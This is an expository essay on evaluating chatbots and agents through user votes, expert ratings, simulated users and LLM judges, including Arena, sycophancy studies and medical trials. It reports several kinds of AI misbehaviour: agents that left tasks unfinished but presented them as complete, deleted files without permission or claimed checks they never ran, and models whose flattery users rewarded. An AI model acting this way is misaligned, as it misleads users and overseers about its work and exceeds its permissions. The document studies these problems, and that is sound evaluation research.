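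The 243,000 conversations that Chiang and colleagues describe averaged 1.3 turns, counting a message and its answer as one turn. In the operators' 2025 data, published in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, 17.76% of conversations were multi-turn at the first vote, so in about 82% the user voted after a single answer from each model. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) reports that 73% of 7,000 votes on models with web search were such single-answer votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports 89% for Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government.

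An Arena vote is usually a turn-level comparison. If Maya asks for a main course without nuts, she can judge which of two recipes she would rather cook, but not whether either model would still leave out nuts in a later shopping list, because she votes and leaves before asking for one. The performance losses that Laban and colleagues measured over several turns therefore hardly affect the score.

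When users continue a conversation before voting, both models receive the same second message even if it answers only one of them, which causes the cascading bias that Ma and colleagues described. In their study, an Arena-style test correlated with the annotators' conversation ratings at 0.55 in English and 0.835 in Chinese, well below their own method with a shared history. These figures are rough because the study used only five chatbots in each language. Their test also used Elo scores, which depend on the order of the contests, and Arena has since replaced Elo with the Bradley–Terry model.

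A 2025 redesign brought Arena closer to the shared-history approach. When a user continues after voting, two new models respond, both with the winning answer in their history. About 70% of votes are still the first in a session. LMArena found that Google's Gemini models won less often in later votes than in first votes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often. The win rates of the two Gemini 2.5 models fell less when the previous winner was also a Gemini model.

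LMArena votes suggest that Gemini models do better when Gemini models wrote the earlier turns of the conversation. But Khraishi and colleagues used automatic scoring and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when the earlier turns came from other companies' models than when they were its own. The difference may come from the voters, since someone who has just voted for a Gemini answer probably likes the way Gemini writes and is more likely to vote for it again, whatever the earlier turns contain.

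### Votes and experts' labels

Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of the votes on battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, and two weaker models, using 160 battles per pairing. Graduate students at Berkeley served as experts. They read the prompts and answers without knowing which model wrote which, looked up facts, and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

| How often two judges agreed | Against Llama-2-13b | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
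|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues call the agreement between voters and experts high, and conclude that the votes are of decent quality. The figures make no allowance for chance, though, and these contests were very one-sided. Expert 1 preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 89.4% of its battles with Llama. A person who picked GPT-4-Turbo every time without reading a word would therefore have matched this expert in 89.4% of battles, well above the voters' 72.8%. Two judges who favoured GPT-4-Turbo as often as the voters and expert 1 did, but chose the battles at random, would agree about 75% of the time. (This ignores ties, which could shift the figure somewhat.)

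For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the same calculation gives a chance agreement of 67% between the voters and expert 1 and 71% between the voters and expert 2. Actual agreement was higher, particularly with expert 2. The experts agreed with each other 79.4% of the time, only a little above the 76% expected by chance. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether a single vote is right, but much better evidence for the system-level result, since voters and experts all put GPT-4-Turbo far ahead of the other two models.

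Voters gave the weaker models more wins than the experts did. GPT-4-Turbo won 81.2% of its battles with Llama according to voters, and 86.9% or 89.4% according to the experts. Chiang and colleagues attribute the gap in agreement mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked false statements. Random votes would also give weaker models more wins, because they pull every result towards 50%. If roughly a fifth to a quarter of the votes were random, that alone would explain the voters' lower figures against both models.

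### Facts that voters don't check

Arena acknowledges that users' votes may not reflect factual accuracy, and in July 2026 it added a ranking that takes accuracy into account. A program samples battles, splits each answer into separate claims, and keeps the claims that a web search could settle. AI search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison. The new ranking weights these comparisons at 25% and users' votes at 75%.

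The operators have labelled more than 2 million claims. In ordinary text conversations, 87% of claims were true and the average answer contained five. If errors fell at random, about half of all answers with five claims would include at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in difficult answers, so the actual share may be lower, but voters must often be choosing between answers that contain mistakes.

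Preference and factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation. Users generally preferred Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest models were more factual. A long answer full of facts can look thorough and win a vote while adding errors. The factual score has the opposite weakness, because a model can avoid false claims by making no claims at all, so Arena gives votes most of the weight. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), users have to switch the factual ranking on, so the standard ranking is still based only on votes.

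*Search Arena* (Miroyan et al., 2026) found that the number of citations in an answer influenced users' preferences even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. Users can see at a glance how many links an answer has, but they have to open the links to check their quality, so the number of citations can stand in for actual reliability.

### Adjusting for length and style

In 2024, LMArena introduced style control, which adds the differences in length and formatting between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry model. The model can then estimate how much of a win is associated with presentation and how much with the system itself. Zilinskas and colleagues extended the method to vocabulary and sentence structure, using 127,092 French votes on 116 models.

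They measured each difference in standard deviations, a unit for how much answers typically vary. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, after controlling for everything else they measured. The figure was 8% for longer answers and 17% for a more varied vocabulary. On Arena's scale, 11% higher odds correspond to about 18 points. The first and seventh models in the November ranking were 24 points apart, so bold text alone could matter a good deal at the top if Arena's voters resemble the French ones.

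The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats its answers heavily, fell 48 places. But the adjusted ranking matched outside tests of ability no more convincingly than the raw one. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both rankings, to show how much the ranking depends on presentation.

Presentation can be part of an answer's quality. A recipe may be longer because it gives the oven temperature, and a heading may help a user find the dessert while cooking. Style control removes some of the credit for useful presentation along with any reward for decoration, and the votes alone can't separate the two. The user judging the conversation knows which answer was easier to use but records only which one won.

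### The Leaderboard Illusion and the operators' reply

In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticised how Arena treated the companies it ranked. Some large developers could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised a score by about 100 points. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. Developers can use this data to train a model on the kind of questions voters ask.

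Suppose a company privately tests ten identical copies of one model, and each collects 1,000 votes against opponents of equal strength. Chance gives each score a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of the ten scores will on average be about 17 points (1.54 standard errors) above the model's true score. That is enough to gain many places when 23 points cover sixteen ranks. A gain of 100 points would require scores that vary much more, either because the copies get fewer votes or because the versions really differ in appeal.

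LMArena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, disputed the simulation, and pointed out that it listed scores only for models that developers released. But it had not published how many private versions each company tested. LMArena's *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* (2025), published in the same month as the reply, gave only the total number of pre-release evaluations, which was more than 300.

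The current rules, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several unreleased versions. If a company then releases one, its score is preliminary until enough new votes have come in. The new votes remove the part of the gain that came from luck. In the example with ten identical copies, the winner would drop back by about 17 points.

If ten versions of a model really differ, and one wins because it praises the user's question and writes in tidy lists, it will go on winning after its release. The final score would accurately measure what voters prefer, but collecting more votes can't establish whether they prefer the version that helps them most.

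### Voters who become harder to please

The judges also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only battles between fixed model versions, so the systems stayed the same while the public went on judging them. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

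The rankings were much more stable. During 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner did not change, although voters rejected both answers increasingly often. People seem to have raised their standard for an acceptable answer without changing which of two answers they preferred. Models on the site improved between May 2023 and August 2024, and an average model from the last month would have beaten an average one from the first in about 78% of contests. Yet "both are bad" votes rose slightly, from 19.4% to 20.6% of the total.

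Regular voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Voters who joined later were also harsher from their first vote, which suggests that better AI elsewhere had already raised their expectations. A company that tracks its own users' ratings could easily mistake such a change for a decline in its product.

Another explanation is hard to exclude when users judge their own conversations, because the person who votes also writes the prompt. Someone with a year's practice may ask trickier questions as well as expect better answers. When Chen and colleagues allowed for the language, length and difficulty of the prompts, the rise barely shrank. But the public data contain only labels for the prompts, not the prompts themselves, so they could have missed some of the change in questions. They also tracked voters by network address, which a family or an office may share.

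Their remedy is to keep some unchanged pairs of models in circulation as a reference. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from other models' battles and subtracted it from that model's trend. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### Approving an agent's work

Arena now ranks more than chat answers. In June 2026, Arena (2026) introduced a ranking of agents, systems that carry out tasks such as writing software or preparing documents. Two agents can't easily share one user's project, so each session gets one randomly chosen model and the ranking dispenses with pairwise votes. It originally combined five signals:

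- whether the user finally marks the task as a success or a failure;
- whether the user's messages contain more praise or more complaints;
- whether the user accepts the agent's attempt to correct a mistake;
- how quickly the agent recovers from a failed command;
- whether it tries to use a tool that doesn't exist.

The last two measures come from the computer and don't depend on anyone's opinion. The others are participants' judgments, which depend on what the participant can see. Users know whether the finished website looks the way they wanted, but they may not know that the agent skipped its tests. Arena found that agents occasionally left part of a task undone and presented it as complete, and a user who didn't notice would press the approval button.

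In October, a separate Alignment Index began to measure such conduct. It covers 27 models and 90,000 sessions. Arena reports that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have carried out checks that they had not. On 18 November, Arena again changed the method behind the main agent ranking.

These changes make Arena's results less dependent on what users notice, but another addition makes them more dependent on it. Arena's *Product Changelog* records that since July 2026 the site has also offered rankings from programs trained on millions of past votes. These programs are quick and don't tire, but they will also tend to reproduce whatever the voters liked, including answers whose mistakes they missed.

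Arena's operators also have a commercial interest. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reports annualised revenue of $100 million from a paid evaluation service. This gives outsiders a good reason to want the votes made public, though it doesn't show that any ranking is wrong. Arena publishes its ranking software and a fraction of its data.

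### When people approve of flattery

Voters on Arena at least see a second answer. Users of an ordinary chatbot usually see only one, which they can rate thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so they have no sign that a more critical reply was possible.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable. The updated model praised poor ideas and encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check.

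Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results and released the update. It had no specific test for flattery. Several changes went into the update together, so the episode doesn't show how much harm the ratings alone did.

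Controlled experiments give clearer evidence. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared eleven models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, they randomly assigned participants to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model that tended to take their side or with one that didn't.

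People who talked to the agreeable model were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Participants were randomly assigned, so the differences probably didn't arise because people who seek out flattery chose the agreeable model. Participants were no more likely to see the agreeable model as biased. They could tell whether the conversation felt supportive, but they knew only their own side of the quarrel, and the other person did not rate the answers.

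The experiment measured intentions shortly after a conversation, so it can't show whether people went on to damage their friendships. But a developer who chose between these two models by user ratings would pick the one that made people less willing to apologise.

Anthropic's researchers looked for something similar in everyday use. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude to find cases where the assistant might distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's theory that strangers are following them, or write a message to a partner that the user sends unchanged. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

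Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe potential for such harm more favourably than the average conversation. Ratings fell below the average when the transcript contained signs that the harm had happened, with people acting on the assistant's words or adopting its judgments. But people who seemed to have taken on false beliefs still gave high ratings.

That exception makes sense, because people who regret sending a message know that something went wrong, while people who now believe a false theory don't, and so have no reason to give a negative rating. These findings are observational, cover only people who chose to leave a rating, and depend on automated analysis of the transcripts. Still, they agree with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues on the main point, and they come from people using the models for their own needs.

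### Patients who can't tell which answer is right

An outside standard can reveal what user ratings miss. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial at Oxford that gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom short medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, on a scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

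The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | A relevant condition | The right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either question. They were worse at naming a relevant condition, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high. ChatBench found a similar drop in performance between a model working alone and a person using it to answer exam questions, but that person could copy the question. In the trial, people had to decide which symptoms to mention, and many left out something important.

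The models' answers also contributed to the failures. They often included several possible conditions, and participants didn't reliably choose the right one. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain. The model's advice to one was to lie down in a dark room, and its advice to the other was to get emergency care. Neither could notice the inconsistency, because each saw only one answer.

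Participants in such a trial can judge whether a reply is clear, polite and reassuring, but they would need medical knowledge to judge whether the model has asked about the symptom that matters. A satisfaction score would therefore have missed most of what the trial found. The scenarios were invented, and real patients might describe their symptoms more fully because they have felt them, or less clearly because they are frightened. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a test that gives the model the whole scenario can't show whether they do.

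### Actors and specialists

*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* compared Google's medical chatbot AMIE with 20 primary care doctors in text consultations covering 149 cases. Actors played the patients and didn't know whether they were talking to AMIE or to a doctor. The study collected ratings from both the actors and specialists who assessed the consultations afterwards, so each group could cover part of what the other missed. Both groups rated AMIE above the doctors.

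The actors could judge whether they had felt listened to and whether the explanation made sense. The specialists could judge whether the questions covered the dangerous possibilities, and whether the diagnosis and the plan were right. The specialists rated AMIE above the doctors on 28 of 32 measures. AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate than the doctors' when the specialists checked them against the case answers.

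Agreement between the two groups makes it unlikely that AMIE outscored the doctors merely by being pleasant, but it doesn't show that the actors could judge clinical quality. They might have given high marks to a warm, fluent consultation with the wrong diagnosis, and only the specialists' evaluation would have caught the error. Typing also suited the chatbot better than the doctors, who normally see or hear their patients. This disadvantage affected both sets of ratings, so their agreement can't correct for it.

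### Attackers who mark their own attacks

The problem of users judging their own conversations also arises in red-teaming, where people deliberately try to make a system produce harmful replies. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected nearly 39,000 attacks on Anthropic's early models. After each conversation, the attackers rated their own success on a five-point scale.

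Other people then also rated the attacks in a sample of the transcripts. These reviewers agreed with one another only moderately, and agreement dropped when the researchers included the attacker's own rating. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that attackers and reviewers may have different ideas of what counts as a successful attack.

Attackers know what they wanted from the model. One who wanted a workable method for picking a lock and got a vague paragraph about tools knows the attempt failed, while a reviewer may see a reply about lock-picking and count it as a success. But attackers have put effort into the attempt, and they may not know whether the instructions would work. Someone who gets a model to describe a dangerous chemical reaction may count it as a success when a chemist would see that the recipe is useless.

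## Designs that separate the user from the judge

Ganguli and colleagues found that attackers and reviewers judged the same transcripts differently. Most live tests collect only the user's score, so researchers can't detect such a difference. To separate the user from the judge, researchers have had strangers judge the conversations, replaced the user with a copy of the chatbot, or used language models as the user, the judge or both.

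### One person talks and others compare

In ACUTE-Eval, which Li, Weston and Roller proposed in 2019, readers compare two finished conversations side by side, each with a different chatbot. The chatbots' lines are in colour, and the people's lines are in grey to draw attention away from them.

The tests of question wording used a very easy case, comparing a conversation between two people with one in which a weak chatbot kept repeating itself. Among the questions about engagement, asking which speaker readers would prefer for a long conversation did best, with 87.5% agreement. But the best question here may not be the best one for telling two good assistants apart.

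Their precautions against careless readers are more clearly useful. Each reader's first comparison had a known answer, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone who got it wrong or never explained a choice. They also limited each reader to a few comparisons, because early trials were harder to repeat when one person had too much influence on the results. When they showed readers two conversations with the same chatbot, the votes split almost evenly, as they should.

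When the same reader compares two conversations, the reader's leniency largely cancels out. Researchers can also compare a new chatbot with old ones without running the old ones again.

The user still affects the result, though. The main comparison covered seven chatbots. Conversations for three came from a 2018 competition and for another three from a 2019 study, while Li, Weston and Roller collected the seventh chatbot's themselves. Different people talked to each group of chatbots, under different conditions. If one group of users was livelier, its chatbots had an easier test, and grey text doesn't correct for that. The chatbot with the new conversations ranked first and may well have been the best, but this design can't rule out that its users gave it an easier test.

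The evidence that ACUTE-Eval is more sensitive than Likert ratings is mixed. Among chatbots that discuss Wikipedia topics, ACUTE-Eval detected 8 significant differences and Likert ratings detected 6. For nine pairs of other chatbots, Likert ratings from earlier studies detected 5 significant differences in how engaging the chatbots were. ACUTE-Eval detected 3 when readers compared conversations with humans, and all 9 when they compared self-chats, in which a chatbot talks to itself.

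### A chatbot that talks to itself

Self-chats need no users, so they are cheap to collect, and no user's skill or mood affects them. But the chatbot's own habits shape both sides of the conversation. In the comparison by Li, Weston and Roller, self-chats put six of the seven chatbots in the same order as conversations with people did. The seventh, from the company Hugging Face, ranked fourth in conversations with people but last in self-chats. Its self-chats soon deteriorated, and the other chatbots beat it in 58% to 82% of comparisons. Users would not have had this experience, because a person would have changed the subject.

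People still judged those self-chats, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues also replaced the judge with a formula that combines automatic measures of sentiment, meaning and engagement. *Towards a Proper Evaluation of Automated Conversational Systems* (Sanders, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) reports that the formula's scores for six chatbots correlated above 0.7 with the ratings of people who had talked to them. That is encouraging, but six chatbots is a very small sample, and the formula's weights were learned from human ratings.

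Sanders and colleagues ran a more demanding test, asking whether real users would confirm an earlier result from self-chat. Their chatbot tries to persuade people to give to charity. Before each message, the planning version drafts two replies, simulates two short continuations of each, and sends the reply with the better predicted outcome. The other version replies without planning. In automatically scored self-chats, the planning version had shown warmer sentiment and a stronger intention to donate.

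Thirty students then talked to one of the two versions, fifteen to each, without knowing which. Each student exchanged 5 to 15 turns with it and answered 19 questions. The analysis left out one student from each group whose answers were unusual.

The students confirmed part of the result. They found the planning version friendlier (p = 0.036) and perhaps more confident (p = 0.050). The study found no evidence that they were more inclined to donate, and they were less willing to use the chatbot again (p = 0.015).

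With 14 people per group, a study can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so it could have missed a modest effect on donations. The p-values come from one-sided tests, which are reasonable for friendliness because the self-chats had already suggested the direction of the effect. Nobody had predicted the lower willingness to return, so a two-sided p-value of 0.03 is fairer for that result, and with 19 questions about one such result would turn up by chance. The planning version also took 5 to 10 seconds to reply, a delay likely to annoy users.

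Sanders and colleagues suspect that the planning version was too pushy, although the students' answers about pressure did not differ significantly. They point to a 2017 study of negotiating programs that found the same contrast more directly. Programs that planned ahead bargained harder, and people walked away without a deal more often, but copies of the programs did not. A test that uses a copy as the user can therefore reward behaviour that drives people away.

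### Different partners, different scores

One remedy is to have chatbots talk to each other. In *Spot the Bot* (2020), people read conversations between bots, mixed with conversations between bots and people, and decided whether each speaker was human. *ChatMatch* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) also replaced the human judges with a program. Seven chatbots played a tournament in which each met every other twice for 100 exchanges, and the program scored them on qualities such as consistency and relevance.

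For comparison, four people talked to all seven chatbots and ranked them. ChatMatch's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.81 with theirs, and Spot the Bot's had 0.71. If there were no ties, ChatMatch ordered 2 of the 21 pairs of chatbots differently from these people and Spot the Bot ordered 3 differently, which is too small a gap to favor either method. But ChatMatch took three minutes, while Spot the Bot took each judge about an hour. Talking to all the chatbots and ranking them took each person about an hour and a half.

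The result of a tournament between chatbots depends on which chatbots enter. Chatbots tend to repeat themselves when they talk to something very similar to themselves, and scoring programs penalize repetition. Sato, Kishinami and colleagues (2022), in *Bipartite-play Dialogue Collection for Practical Automatic Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, show that a researcher could therefore lower a rival's ranking by choosing which other chatbots to include. They propose a fixed set of public partners for all studies to use. A company could then test a private chatbot against these partners and compare its score with published ones.

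A test of this method used 11 chatbots and 24 fixed partners. Crowdworkers had read and scored 50 conversations between people and each chatbot, with five readers per conversation. For this group of chatbots, the rank correlation with the crowdworkers' overall scores was 0.77 for self-chats and 0.85 for both a full tournament and the fixed partners.

One example shows how much the conversation partner matters. A chatbot playing a sales manager chatted sensibly with a strong partner about work and chess. When a weaker partner kept asking where the chatbot's company was, it said the Midwest and then, one reply later, Los Angeles. Each conversation showed something different about the chatbot, and a test with only one of the partners would have missed what the other brought out.

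The latest work measures this dependence instead of trying to remove it. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) tests full-duplex speech models, which listen and talk at the same time and so can interrupt or murmur agreement. The study paired three open models with themselves and with each other in 7,560 one-minute conversations. Each model had a role to play. In one scenario, a hotel employee must not reveal which cottage a guest is in, while a caller tries to find out.

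Raon-SpeechChat revealed its secret in 39% of conversations with a copy of itself, 41% with a second model and 63% with a third, so testing it only in self-chat would have given the most favorable result. The partner mattered much less for some other scores. When the partner kept drifting off topic, the model itself accounted for 96% of the explained variation in how well it kept to its role. But whether a model took its turn when its partner stopped talking depended mainly on the partner.

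Kim and colleagues had a language model judge anonymised transcripts in which the opening speaker was always "Speaker A". They swapped which model opened, so that a preference for the first speaker would cancel out. The finding that the partner matters is solid, but no person talked to the models or judged them, so how they would behave with a human caller remains open.

### A language model as the user

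Conversations between chatbots have no user with a problem to solve, so researchers now give a language model a goal and have it act as the user. Laban and colleagues did this when they gave models instructions piece by piece. The same model often rates the conversation too, replacing both the human user and the human judge.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared such simulated users with 451 people. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop, such as changing a flight. The people and 31 simulated users gave the same agent the same 165 tasks.

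The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. With most of the general-purpose simulated users it did better, and with the most helpful ones it reached 77.8%. The transcripts suggest why:

- About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.
- GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and people in 15%.
- Simulated users tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, while people let the details out gradually.
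- When something went wrong, people complained, and simulated users calmly tried another approach.

The simulated users also judged the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 scored it higher than people did, by 55% of the width of the scale for how human it seemed and by 18% for overall quality, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task was done. The benchmark's automatic check of the final database also disagreed with people, who considered 70.6% of the tasks it marked as failed to be successes. The check requires an exact match with one expected result, but a request can have other valid solutions.

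These people were acting out tasks from a card, so they were probably more patient than real customers, such as someone whose own flight has been cancelled. The true gap may therefore be wider.

The errors also vary with the customer and the task. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the shopper. Simulated users overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a company that tested only with simulated users would know least about how its agent serves those customers.

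Training models on real conversations to act as users may lower assistants' scores without making those scores more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, describes work by Naous and colleagues in which assistants appeared to perform substantially worse with simulators trained this way. Zhou and colleagues also tried four models with special training of this kind and found lower success rates than with people. They attribute this to the simulators, which had trouble following the task and in one case sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

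Instructing a model to behave more like a human can overshoot. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, studied simulated meetings and debates in which one model writes every participant's lines. This task differs from playing a user but presents a similar difficulty. On a scale from 1 to 10 for consistency, real meetings averaged 5.2, and GPT-4.1's simulated ones averaged between 8.2 and 9.6. When the instructions also asked for misunderstandings and evasions as frequent as those in the conversation so far, the score fell as low as 1.3.

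After further training on real meetings, GPT-4.1 scored 5.3, almost exactly the human figure. But a turn-by-turn count of specific behaviours showed that it now repeated itself far more than people do, with one speaker after another agreeing that "that's right". This fault did not show up in the dialogue-level score, so researchers who check simulated users only with overall scores could miss similar faults.

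### Which replacement does the damage

When a language model both plays the user and judges the conversation, either role could make its ratings disagree with people's. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that separate the two effects. In the study, 107 crowdworkers held 909 conversations with nine assistants, either to solve a maths problem or to write a document, and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then rated those same conversations, and also conversations in which it had played the user.

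The table gives rank correlations with the participants' ratings. Each correlation comes from 27 averages, one for each assistant at each difficulty level or document type.

| Who talks | Who judges | Maths | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o with a user profile | GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o with basic instructions | GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Replacing only the judge did the least damage. Replacing the user as well did more, but a profile of the user recovered much of the loss. The profile described, for example, how long that person's messages were, how much maths they knew and how they gave feedback.

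These figures are probably optimistic. Dou and colleagues tried ten versions of the simulated user and report the best. They also drew each profile from the real conversation whose rating the simulation was meant to predict. If a bad tutor made someone curt, the profile would describe them as curt and so contain some information about the tutor. A researcher testing a new assistant has no such conversation, although Dou and colleagues reuse the old profiles to test new assistants.

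The simulated ratings for document writing hardly varied across the 18 assistants, 17 of which scored between 8.82 and 9.10. The ranking within that range is unlikely to mean much, although people's own ratings were also close together.

Simulation is attractive because it is cheap. A simulated conversation cost about $0.10, while a conversation with a person cost $5.33 for maths and $6.50 for a document.

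### A language model as the judge

Some designs keep people as users but replace the human observer with a model. The model's ratings can agree with participants' ratings more closely than those of hurried human readers, as GPT-4's did with the empathetic chatbots. But a model's bias recurs in every conversation it judges, so it doesn't average out as individual quirks do across many human observers.

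The size of an LLM judge's bias depends on what it is judging. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with trained human annotators on 242 conversations with voice agents for shops and telephone companies. People and models gave similar scores for how efficiently the agent used its turns, but the models' scores for user experience were about twice the human scores. On two measures of safety in the telephone-company conversations, the human scores were three to six times the models' scores.

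Singh and colleagues trace part of the safety gap to calls in which the agent hands the customer to a human colleague, for example to unlock a SIM card. This is the safe thing to do, but the models sometimes gave credit for it and sometimes marked it as a failure to finish the task. All three annotators gave the telephone conversations high safety scores, so the gap doesn't come from one unusual annotator.

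One weakness of the study is that its researchers work for a company, Sprinklr. Another is that they compared averages over sets of conversations, which doesn't show how often a model and a person agree about a single call. One annotator also gave the shop conversations identical scores in all three versions of the test, which is unlikely if the annotator scored each version separately. The broad contrast between counting turns and judging safety is still plausible, because a transcript shows the number of turns, while safety depends on what should have happened.

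Shoaeinaeini and colleagues simulated hotel and restaurant bookings in which models served as both customer and judge. An assistant that adapted to the customer's personality won 60% of the satisfaction comparisons and lost 35%, but its answers were less truthful. Because no real customer was involved, they describe the satisfaction score as an observer's judgment of presumed satisfaction. Combining satisfaction and truthfulness in one score could have hidden the drop in truthfulness.

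### Keeping both ratings

Participants know whether they got what they wanted, but observers are better placed to notice contradictions and check facts, so a sensible design collects ratings from both. The participant rates whether the conversation met their need, whether they understood the answers and whether they would use them. At least three observers rate factual accuracy, consistency and safety, and the researcher reports the two sets of scores separately.

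Maya's conversation shows why the user's and observers' scores should be kept separate. She gives it 4 because she has a menu she likes. The observers give it 1 for safety because of the flaked almonds, which could put a guest in hospital. An average of 2.5 would suggest a mediocre conversation and hide from the developer that the assistant is pleasant to use but unsafe.

Two additions would make the scores easier to interpret. Before the conversation, Maya could write down what she needs, including the nut allergy and the broken oven, and the observers could read her note with the transcript to learn some of what she knows. However, writing the note may make her first message clearer than usual. After she has given her rating, the researcher could show her the faults the observers found and ask whether she had noticed them. Unlike a single rating, her answer would show whether she had missed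 the almonds or hadn't minded them.

### What it costs

Suppose a company tests 4 assistants with 100 conversations each and has three observers rate every conversation. That makes 4 × 100 × 3 = 1,200 ratings. By the timings from the study of behaviour labels, they would take

- 1,200 × 2.8 minutes = 56 hours, if each observer rates the whole conversation;
- 1,200 × 19.9 minutes = 398 hours, if each observer gives every reply a Likert rating.

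The observers would cost $1,120 or $7,960 at the $20 an hour that Dou and colleagues paid. The 400 conversations would cost another $2,100 to $2,600 at their prices.

The 2.8-minute figure comes from small talk with the chatbots of 2021 and doesn't include time for looking anything up. Singh and colleagues' annotators, who traced errors through each call and compared it with an ideal version, needed 24 to 36 minutes per case. At that pace, 1,200 ratings would take 480 to 720 hours. A company that wants its observers to check medical or legal claims should budget time closer to this.

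A mixed plan takes less time. Three observers rate each of the 400 conversations as a whole, which takes 56 hours, and then rate every reply in 20 conversations per assistant, which takes another 80 hours. The researcher should pick those 20 at random, because turn-level averages from only the worst conversations would not represent the assistant's overall performance.

### Who talks to which assistant

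Separating the user from the judge doesn't help if different kinds of people talk to different assistants. Dou and colleagues assigned assistants at random after participants had chosen their own problem or topic. Chance still affected the results. When two people brought the same maths problem to the same assistant, they gave different ratings in 85% of cases, and in 35% of cases only one of them reached the right answer.

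Having every participant use all four assistants removes more of this variation. The order then matters, because participants judge later assistants against the first. With assistants A, B, C and D, the researcher can assign a quarter of the participants to each of four orders: ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each assistant then appears equally often in each position and directly after each of the others.

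Maya can't sensibly plan the same dinner four times, because by the second attempt she already has a menu. She could instead list four things she needs help with, and the researcher could assign them to the assistants at random. Her four tasks won't be equally hard, but over 100 participants no assistant should get many more hard tasks than the others.

Neither participants nor observers should know which assistant is which. Hiding the name on the screen isn't enough, because assistants sometimes name themselves or their maker. Someone has to remove those lines from the transcripts, along with users' remarks such as "the last one was better". Observers should read the four assistants' conversations in a shuffled order and shouldn't see the participant's rating, which would influence their own. A familiar style of headings and bullet points may still reveal which assistant wrote a reply, and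 the researcher can ask observers to guess which one they are reading to find out how often this happens.

### How many conversations and how many observers

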